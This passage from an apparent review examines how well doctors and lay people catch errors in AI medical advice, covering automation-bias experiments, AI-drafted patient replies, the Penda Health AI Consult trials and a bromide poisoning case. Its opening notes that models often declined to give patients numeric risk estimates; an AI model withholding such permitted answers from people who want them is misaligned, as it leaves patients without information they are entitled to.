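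Models may also be less likely to answer the people who most want an answer. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* tested whether models would put a number on words like those doctors use to describe the risk of a side effect. Patients tend to prefer numbers, but the models often declined to give one, especially when the question sounded anxious or the condition was severe. When they did give a number, it was closer to what lay people assume such words mean than to the clinical guidelines, so giving a number had risks too.

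## Experiments on whether doctors and patients catch wrong answers

If a model's confidence is as high for its dangerous answers as for its good ones, the last check is the person who reads them. To estimate how often people catch errors, researchers give them advice containing known errors and count how many end up in their decisions.

The main reason to expect doctors and patients to catch few wrong answers is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people who work with automated systems both overlook problems that the system fails to flag and act on its wrong advice. In one experiment, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, and they corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. A doctor with a full inbox faces much the same choice when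 deciding whether to send a draft as it stands or rewrite it.

### Drafted replies in a doctor's inbox

More than 100 health systems use language models to draft replies to the messages that patients send through online portals. A doctor reviews each draft before sending it. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this review step in a simulation with 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area. Each doctor reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained a serious error.

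Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

The doctors missed two-thirds of these errors on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, only five flagged the problem with the sick child, and just one fixed all four drafts. In the earlier comparison of two imaginary models, readers of the newer one caught 40% of its errors. If they caught only a third, as these doctors did, about 27 of that model's 40 errors per thousand answers would reach patients, rather than 24.

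Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited a faulty draft but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would therefore overestimate how carefully its doctors check drafts.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

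The 33% may not hold in real clinics, because the study tested only 20 doctors and the patients were fictitious, so the doctors did not know them and could not harm them. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who wrote replies without drafts. Some doctors might have given the outdated vaccine advice even without a draft. The drafts are more likely to have caused the errors about the blood clot and the sick child, because a doctor who starts from the patient's message probably has a better chance of recognising an emergency than one who starts from a reassuring reply, but this is a guess without a comparison group.

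### Wrong diagnoses and the missing comparison

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference works. Half of the doctors got the recommendations as the model wrote them. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

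| | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of the faulty advice, which appeared in only three. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap in the other three must be twice the average. Participants would then have diagnosed between 54% and 62% of the faulty cases correctly, depending on whether we double the adjusted or the raw difference. Some of those correct diagnoses did not come from catching an error, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

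The trial is good evidence that doctors with AI training still do much worse when the advice is wrong than when it is right. It is weaker evidence that the wrong advice damaged their judgment, because no group worked without AI. If doctors on their own would have diagnosed 60% of these cases correctly, the sound advice helped a great deal and the faulty advice had almost no effect. If they would have diagnosed 85% correctly, most of the gap came from the faulty advice lowering their accuracy. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities. It also can't show whether the course made doctors more careful, because everyone took it.

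In 2026, the same group ran another trial with 72 physicians, adding accuracy information and a traffic-light signal to the advice to test whether this would reduce automation bias.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) included the comparison that Qazi's first trial lacked. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using 40 deliberately difficult cases. An assistant built on GPT-4o followed each conversation and suggested diagnoses, which the software showed to the doctor in some consultations, chosen at random, and hid in the rest.

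When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations if the doctor could see the suggestion and in 38.8% if it was hidden. So much of the agreement that looks like blind trust would have happened anyway. The 17-point difference may be automation bias, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). If it is real, seeing the wrong suggestion led doctors to make about 28% of the errors they would otherwise have avoided.

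The assistant's errors overlapped with the doctors', and doctors are least able to catch the errors they share, because the advice confirms what they already think. A difficult case can lead both to the same mistake. The assistant also received only the conversation, so a doctor who asked about the wrong symptoms gave it the wrong evidence.

Both kinds of match count as residual harm, since the patient gets the wrong diagnosis either way, but only the extra 17 points bear on whether AI makes doctors worse. On balance, the AI made these doctors better, because the right diagnosis was among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% without. However, the doctors without suggestions had no reference works either, and one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

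### Explanations, lists and sources

A doctor can check advice more easily if it contains something to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The other three each received GPT-4's advice in a different format, and the researchers left its natural errors in place.

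| Format of the advice | Cases where GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong (of 20) | How often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 5 | 25–31% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each briefly justified | 7 | 63–80% | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 4 | 30% | 12.2 points |

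The radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare diagnosis, even though the reasoning was about three times as long and presumably more persuasive. Spitzer and colleagues think the radiologists could check each step against what they knew. They did much worse with the ranked list, perhaps because they took its five options as a complete set and didn't think of a sixth.

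That comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 made errors on different cases in each format. The 30% comes from only four cases and the 63–80% from seven. Some of the extra three may have been cases that radiologists tend to get wrong in the same way, but we can't tell without a measure like Cusacovich's hidden suggestions. When the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

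By contrast, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased output removed much of the benefit, and adding more reasoning did not restore it. Reasoning may help only readers who know enough to find the faulty step.

Sources can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors answered questions alone and then with a model that cited sources, giving 736 paired responses. The doctors also judged whether each source supported the model's answer. The table compares answers with at least one supporting source to answers with none.

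| Situation | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, model right: doctor switches to the right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Doctor right at first, model wrong: doctor keeps the right answer | 92% | 35% |

Doctors were more likely to adopt the model's answer when they judged that a source supported it, whether or not the answer was correct. They gave up a correct answer 65% of the time with a supporting source and 8% of the time without one. The effect of the source itself is probably smaller than this difference, because doctors who already found the answer convincing may have been readier to see the source as supporting it. Still, a genuine source that seems to support a wrong answer is close to the worst case for a reader who checks, because checking reassures her that the answer is right.

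### What lay readers believe

Patients have less medical knowledge than doctors to check an answer against. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer questions from the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI's answers. About 100 people without medical expertise then each read ten question-and-answer pairs, without knowing whether a doctor or the AI had written each answer. The pairs came from a pool of 30 doctors' answers, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers.

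| Source of the answer | Called valid | Trust (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Readers rejected 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 19% of the doctors' answers. They may have been judging by clarity, since they rated the AI's answers as easier to understand. One person had asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is to drain the air around the collapsed lung. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to, and a lay reader could easily mistake that caution for good judgment.

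In another of Shekar's experiments, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and they were right about half the time. Telling readers the source made little difference to their ratings of low-accuracy answers.

The 13% is not a true detection rate, because many of the low-accuracy answers were not clearly wrong. An answer counted as low accuracy if three physicians rated it "maybe" accurate and the fourth said yes. The readers also weren't ill and had no reason to look anything up. GPT-3 is very old, but its age matters less in a study of readers than in a study of the model. A newer model would make fewer such errors, but it is unlikely that it would write them less clearly.

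Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured how fluent text affects people's responses to a wrong answer. They asked 623 lay people to decide whether skin photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without the prediction of an image classifier, which was right on ten and wrong on two. Some people saw only the classifier's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a model that can read images.

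GPT-4V had to justify whatever verdict it was given, so it argued for the wrong ones too. For one harmless mole, it pointed out that the two halves did not match, which is a real warning sign of melanoma. The mole was irregular, so a reader who checked the photograph would have found the explanation confirmed.

| Change in lay accuracy | Verdict only | With GPT-4V's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the verdict was right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
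| When the verdict was wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |

Wrong verdicts did significantly more damage when they came with a written explanation than when they were shown alone. The explanation still raised overall accuracy more than the verdict alone (7.7 points against 4.8), because right verdicts were five times as common as wrong ones. If people's reactions to right and wrong verdicts did not change with the error rate, adding the explanation would raise accuracy more whenever the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time. Persuasive text can therefore make each error harder to catch and still help on average, provided that a wrong answer does not do much more harm than a right answer does good.

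Across all the groups in this experiment, the AI's help raised accuracy by 6.1 points overall and by 11.1 points on harmless moles. Since half of the photographs showed melanomas, the gain on those works out to about one point. People raised fewer false alarms, which are the less serious error, but missed nearly as many cancers as before.

### How far expertise protects

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. With the AI's help, the share who put the right disease first rose by about 21 points, from 11.5%. Wrong suggestions hardly lowered their accuracy, regardless of the type of explanation given. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which discusses the version of the study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, describes expertise as a firewall. In it, Xu explains that experts can check an explanation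 against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence.

This resilience is less impressive because the doctors, who were wrong nearly nine times out of ten without help, had few right answers to abandon. Xu and colleagues also tested 320 medical students on the same task and found that a larger share of them were right only when the AI was right. This supports the idea that experience protects against AI errors, but the difference was modest, about seven percentage points after adjustment.

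*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% for the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers. Experience clearly helped, but the most experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. No language model took part, so the radiologists were trusting a label with no persuasive text.

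It may also matter whether doctors see the AI's suggestion before or after making their own diagnosis. In Xu's experiment, with written explanations, the share of doctors who were right only when the AI was right was 19 points higher among those who saw the suggestion first than among those who diagnosed first. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders, so the result is a reason to test a rule that doctors diagnose first, but it does not prove that the rule would prevent many errors.

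### When good advice gets lost

Readers need to accept correct answers as well as catch wrong ones, because a patient can also be harmed by ignoring a correct answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found that members of the public did not benefit from most of the medical knowledge in the models they used.

In a randomised study, 1,298 participants in the UK imagined themselves in one or two of ten medical situations. They chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. Some used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

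When the researchers gave the full scenario directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversation with participants, the three models did so only 66–73% of the time, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that lacked necessary information. The participants' final answers included a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. So in roughly half or more of the conversations where a model named a relevant condition, the participant's final answer did not include one.

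Participants were only somewhat more likely to drop wrong suggestions than right ones. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and participants listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Per hundred conversations, the models made 146 wrong suggestions and 75 right ones, and the final answers contained 82 wrong conditions and 51 right ones. If all the conditions in the final answers had come from the models, participants would have dropped 44% of the wrong suggestions and 32% of the right ones. These figures are rough because some conditions must have come from the participants themselves, but they suggest that participants filtered the suggestions poorly.

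The control group did better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of getting one right. The choice of care matters more for what happens next, and using a model did not measurably improve or worsen it. About 43% of people chose correctly either way, and most errors were underestimates of urgency. Some individual conversations were dangerous, though. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one model reply recommended emergency care and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

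Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these results. For some of the conditions, models scored above 80% on MedQA questions, but participants using those models scored below 20% in the experiment. When GPT-4o simulated the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but it did well on different scenarios than people did.

All three models date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions before giving advice. Someone with a real headache would have more reason to read carefully than someone earning £2.25 for a survey, but would also be more frightened and have no written summary of the symptoms. Bean and colleagues leave open whether better models would close or widen the gap between the model's knowledge and people's actions.

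Doctors can also reject good advice. Physicians in the NOHARM trial left out valuable recommendations from GPT-5.4. This limits what general warnings about AI can achieve, because a warning that makes readers reject more answers, right or wrong, will raise the detection rate but also lose good advice. If a model is right 95% of the time, it gives 19 right answers for every wrong one. Readers need a better way to tell them apart.

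### Comparing the detection rates

The table gives the results as the share of wrong advice that people did not accept. The rates for Qazi's trial and Bean's study depend on the assumptions described above.

| Study | Readers and wrong advice | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues | Lay readers, AI answers of low accuracy | 13% |
| Biro and colleagues | Primary care doctors, faulty drafts | 33% |
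| Bean and colleagues | Public, wrong conditions named by a chatbot | about 44% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Family doctors, wrong visible suggestions | 44% |
| Qazi and colleagues | AI-trained doctors, planted wrong diagnoses | 54–62% |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists, five ranked diagnoses | 20–37% |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists, bare diagnosis or full reasoning | 69–75% |

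Much of the spread arises because the studies defined catching an error differently. Biro's doctors had to correct the error, whereas a radiologist in Spitzer's study could be counted as catching GPT-4's wrong diagnosis even after replacing it with another wrong one. Qazi's figure counts correct final diagnoses, including those of doctors who never saw the advice. A single detection rate for doctors would therefore mean little. Even in the most favourable row, a quarter of the wrong advice remained in place, so hospitals should not assume that a doctor's review removes nearly all of a model's errors.

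Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than natural ones. Researchers want errors that graders can agree on, which favours clear mistakes. They may also plant errors in cases the model would otherwise have got right, which are likely to be easier, so a doctor has a good chance of knowing the answer. Natural errors tend to occur where the case is difficult or the fact is rare, so the reader is also less likely to know the answer. Planted errors could therefore make detection look better than it is.

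On the other hand, a researcher can make a planted error as convincing as possible, while a model's own mistakes sometimes come with contradictions that reveal them. Doctors did not miss the natural errors in Spitzer's and Cusacovich's studies consistently more or less often than the planted ones in Biro's and Qazi's, but the tasks differ too much to show which kind is harder to catch. A fair test would mix natural and planted errors in the same set of drafts.

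### Whether checking gets worse as models improve

These experiments provide some evidence that readers miss plausible errors more often than obvious ones, but they barely test whether readers check less carefully when errors become rare.

None of these experiments showed doctors a subtle and a blatant version of the same medical error. Biro's four errors differed in kind, but each appeared in only one draft, so we can't separate the effect of subtlety from the effects of the draft's other features. The typo was visible in the text, yet at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed it, so readers don't always notice errors they could recognise.

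*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the idea that fluent language worsens automation bias as plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. Xu's experiment comes closest to a direct test, because it varied the persuasiveness of the text around wrong verdicts and randomly assigned lay people to the versions. Its result supports the idea, at least for lay people. The evidence for doctors is mixed. The findings on cited sources suggest a larger effect among doctors, though without random assignment. However, Spitzer's radiologists resisted errors in long, well-argued text about as well as errors in a bare diagnosis.

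No experiment here varied how often a medical language model was wrong and then measured how carefully people checked it. Biro and colleagues suggest that their doctors' attention slipped because most drafts were fine, but they based this on older research on automation and did not compare error rates. A study by Groh and colleagues, cited by Xu and colleagues, used two systems to help doctors identify skin diseases from photographs, one 84% accurate and the other 47%. The gap in doctors' accuracy between light and dark skin grew when they used the weaker system. This shows that a system's accuracy affects the quality of decisions, but it does not show whether doctors checked the better system less.

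Errors were also far more common in these experiments than a strong model's exam scores would suggest. They affected half of the cases for Qazi's treatment group, 22% of Biro's drafts and 17% of the verdicts in Xu's lay experiment, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol gets about 3% of MedQA's questions wrong. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If the same is true of medical errors, all of the detection rates above overstate how often people would catch the best current models' errors. Rarity would make little difference if people miss errors mainly because they lack the knowledge to recognise them.

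An experiment could separate these explanations by giving doctors the same errors among different numbers of correct drafts. Testing a low error rate would require a lot of reading, since the doctors in Biro's study saw four errors in 18 drafts, and at an error rate of 1% each of them would have had to read about 400 drafts to see that many.

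## What is seen in real use

Doctors and patients already read far more AI advice than any experiment could give them, and its errors occur naturally rather than being planted by researchers. So far, researchers observing real use have learned more about how people use these tools, and whether clinicians make fewer mistakes with them, than about how often the advice harms someone.

### A man who ate sodium bromide

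*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him and had decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. Too much bromide causes paranoia and hallucinations, and his blood contained 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

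His doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not establish what he had asked or what the reply was. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer also included bromide, with a note that context matters but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. They think the man had probably read about a substitution meant for another purpose, such as cleaning. If so, the statement may have been true, and the error was the lack of a warning not to eat bromide.

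The case is good evidence that a chatbot's answer can contribute to serious harm, but not that ChatGPT told anyone to eat bromide. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, OpenAI responded to questions about the case by pointing to its terms of service, which state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any condition.

Newer chatbots may handle the question better. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* describes an informal test in October 2026, in which Illingworth asked four of them that question and five common health questions. None made the bromide mistake, but Illingworth found that they left things out.

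### What clinicians remember

Kim and colleagues surveyed clinicians in several countries about their experience with language models. Of 70 respondents, 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of people out of 70, so some respondents probably skipped those questions.

The respondents chose to take part, and people who had caught a model making things up had more reason to do so. Even if the sample were representative, we could infer little from the 91.8% about how often models hallucinate. If only one answer in a thousand contains a hallucination, a clinician who reads ten answers on each of 250 working days has a 92% chance of meeting at least one in a year. Respondents could also report only the hallucinations they had noticed, so some who reported none may have missed them. The 84.7% measures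 opinion about possible harm to patients rather than how many were harmed.

### What doctors ask

Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes research published in October 2026 on OpenEvidence, a clinical tool that answers questions with references. Between January 2024 and June 2026, about 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners sent it 270 million queries. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265.

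About 52% of the queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment, and 14% concerned diagnosis. Most experiments on whether doctors catch errors tested diagnosis, so they may poorly represent the mistakes doctors now have to catch. NOHARM, which graded treatment advice, matches these queries more closely.

Clinicians also often asked about areas outside their own specialty. That is a sensible use of a reference tool, but doctors are least able to recognise wrong answers in those areas. The study did not measure patient outcomes. If one query in 100,000 had led to harm, there would have been 2,700 cases, and perhaps nobody would have connected them.

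Fabricated references, at least, seem to have become rare in OpenEvidence. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 references in its replies to 150 test prompts and could not confirm that any were fabricated. They did not test whether the references supported the claims.

### Drafted replies beside real ones

Patients' messages to their doctors show how models respond when a question leaves out information. For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected 146,000 conversations from the patient portal of a rural American health system. They used about 144,000 to train models, then tested the models' draft replies to 700 messages, 100 of them partly synthetic. They produced the drafts for the study and did not send them to patients.

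The table compares clinicians' replies with drafts from three small models that had no special training for the task.

| The reply contains | Clinicians | Small models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medicines | 30% | 5% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

The models usually gave an opinion, while clinicians were far more likely to ask a question first. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft said the medicine might require some changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question asking whether she might be pregnant. Nothing in the draft would have looked wrong to the patient, and a doctor skimming it could easily have approved it.

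The gap between models and clinicians may be smaller in a busy clinic. For two of the three test sets, the researchers paid clinicians to write ideal replies and gave them a list of themes to cover, including asking questions. The small models trained on real portal replies still asked about symptoms in only 2% of drafts, which suggests that hurried clinicians don't ask very often either. A training method aimed at these themes raised the figure to 29%.

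Seegmiller and colleagues also measured how much of each draft a clinician could keep. On a scale where 1 is a complete match, the best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26 against the clinicians' replies. Clinicians who answered the same message scored only 0.24 against each other, so the model's score doesn't mean that three-quarters of its content was wrong. The study is useful for showing what models leave out, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate, let alone a harm rate.

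### A fallible model that lowered total error

The main evidence that an imperfect model can make care safer comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of training and one year of supervised work. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which advises the officers but leaves every decision to them. It sends their notes to GPT-4o at several points in a visit, then shows green for no concerns, yellow for advice they may open, or red for a warning they must acknowledge.

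*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the officers in each clinic access to the tool. For the rest, the software recorded the model's warnings but did not show them, a setup called *shadow mode*. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

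The table covers the main study period, from March. The error rates are calculated from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

GPT-4o accepted about half of the invented details in one test, but it could still help the officers because their own error rates were high and because it checked their work instead of doing it for them. If AI Consult does not flag a missing step, the patient is usually no worse off than without the tool, whereas a doctor working from a model's drafted reply may leave out a vital step because the draft did.

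The exception is an officer who takes a green signal as proof that there are no errors. The panel found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the model's final signal on treatment was green.

The benefit also depended on whether officers acted on the warnings. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could easily be due to chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached the officers and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The reduction grew to 13%, although the underlying model was the same. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved. This later fell to about 20% in the group with the tool.

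The results call for caution because OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians on the panel. The panel rated notes, and officers with the tool wrote longer ones, so part of the improvement may be better record-keeping. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29), but random disagreement of this kind usually makes a real difference look smaller, so it is unlikely to have produced the improvement.

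### Better notes, but no clear change in patients' health

Fewer errors should eventually make patients healthier, but researchers have not yet shown this at Penda. In the 2025 study, about a week later, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

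A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured health outcomes directly in 9,347 patients who saw 103 clinical officers. Experts again judged diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with the tool, but treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate was about five fewer failures per thousand patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

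With failure rates this low, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, or a large benefit to a few people. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant with a suspicious heart sound who "would have just gone home" without the tool's help. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. As with the bromide case, though, we can't know what would have happened otherwise.

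The trial's safety results are reassuring, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital stays and six deaths) to the tool. When an event does not occur in *n* patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For the 4,693 patients in the AI group, that is about one in 1,560. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, the results are therefore consistent with the tool harming up to about 256 patients a year. Detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

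### How often clinicians followed harmful advice

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of an older version of AI Consult, in which officers pressed a button when they wanted advice. Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, and the audit gives something close to a detection rate from real practice.

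The physicians found hallucinations in 50 replies (3.4%) and potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), so at least 65 of the potentially harmful replies contained no hallucination. This advice mostly involved unsuitable medicines and missed diagnoses. Some hallucinations were odd but not dangerous, such as reading "FGC" as female genital circumcision when the officer meant "fair general condition".

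Officers fully or partly followed the harmful advice in 67 cases and did not act on it in the other 48 (42%), a share well within the range found in the experiments. They acted on helpful advice in only 22% of cases, which makes it look as if they preferred bad advice to good.

This has a less alarming explanation. When the researchers re-examined the replies with the most serious ratings, most had endorsed or overlooked a mistake the officer had already made. An officer could "follow" such a reply by keeping the existing plan, whereas following good advice usually meant changing it. Many of these errors would have happened without the tool, just as the doctors in Cusacovich's study often reached the assistant's wrong diagnosis without seeing it.

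Overall, helpful advice removed or reduced a risk in 118 visits, while harmful advice appeared in the final notes of 67. The audit is weaker evidence of a net benefit than the 2025 study because it had no comparison group and this count does not weigh the errors by severity. Follow-up reviews found no patient who had been harmed.

Officers also failed to act on good advice in the later trial. Reviewers rated 42 of 1,000 red warnings as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, but judged the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. At most 42 of those responses were to unsafe or inappropriate warnings, so most of the rest were probably failures to follow good advice.

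### Why plausible errors go uncounted

Few mistakes at Penda led to a safety report. Staff filed 12 reports during the 2025 study, although, judging by the panel's ratings, around 20,000 of the visits contained a treatment error. Some gap is expected, because the reports are for harm and near misses and many treatment errors do little damage. Still, anyone who relied on the reports would have missed almost all of the problems that the panel found. One report concerned a patient in the first three months of pregnancy who received a medicine that is unsafe at that stage, and AI Consult had not suggested a safer one.

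Patients don't reliably flag errors either. Those who received a medicine the panel judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9% against 12.3%). They may have been satisfied because they got the medicine they wanted.

Harm from a chatbot used at home is even harder to trace. The harm has to become visible, someone has to suspect bad advice, the patient has to mention the chatbot, and someone has to report it. If each step happened half the time, reports would cover about 6% of cases. In the bromide poisoning case, the condition was so unusual that doctors looked for an explanation, but even then the patient did not at first mention taking anything and explained his experiment only as his mind cleared.

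If the woman on lisinopril kept taking it because a chatbot told her to, and her baby was born with damaged kidneys, her doctors would find the drug in her records but might never ask why she had continued. If the chatbot told her only to stop, and she later had a stroke, they would see untreated high blood pressure, which is common even without chatbots.

Reports are also a biased sample, because people report only the errors they notice. If readers had reported every error they caught from the two imaginary models compared earlier, reports would have fallen from 80 with the older model to 16 with the newer one, even though more errors reached patients with the newer model. A hospital that judged safety by its incident reports would think the newer model was far safer.

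### What a surveillance study would need

To estimate a harm rate, researchers would have to sample from all conversations, including those that nobody complained about. They would need the exact question, the model's full answer, the model version and what the reader did next. Some hospitals already keep such records. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) uses 146,681 records from about three months of messages at Stanford Health Care, each containing a patient's message, the AI draft and the clinician's final reply. Reviewers would have to read both the draft and the reply, because in the simulation with faulty drafts, some doctors edited the draft but left the error in.

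*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a blinded evaluation using 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had sent to OpenEvidence, a clinical search tool.

The reviewers would also need the patient's medical record, because an omission may be visible only to someone who knows the history. At least two reviewers should grade each answer for severity, given how often physicians disagree. The study would have to follow patients long enough to see the harm, and the Penda trial's 14 days would be far too short to see damage to a fetus. It would need a comparison group without AI, or reviewers would blame the model for errors that clinicians make anyway. Shadow mode is useful here because it records what the model would have advised in that group.

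Such a study would have to be large. Agweyu and colleagues planned their audit of about 1,500 records to measure a rate of 2% to within one percentage point. By the same calculation, measuring a rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 points would take about 31,000 records. Researchers could reduce the work by reviewing every conversation about high-risk matters, such as pregnancy or chest pain, and a small random sample of the rest, then weighting the results to represent all conversations.

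When patients use a chatbot at home, the developer may have the conversation while a hospital has the medical record. Linking the two would require the patient's consent, and people who agree may use chatbots differently from those who refuse. Agweyu and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring, as is done for new drugs, but they think developers and health systems have little reason to take on the extra work unless regulators require it.

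## Tests of safeguards added around the model

A hospital that rents a language model usually can't retrain it, but it can change the model's instructions, screen the answers with another program, or change what the reader sees. Researchers have tested all three, and the number of harmful errors that remain depends heavily on the model and the kind of error.

### A safety reminder in the prompt

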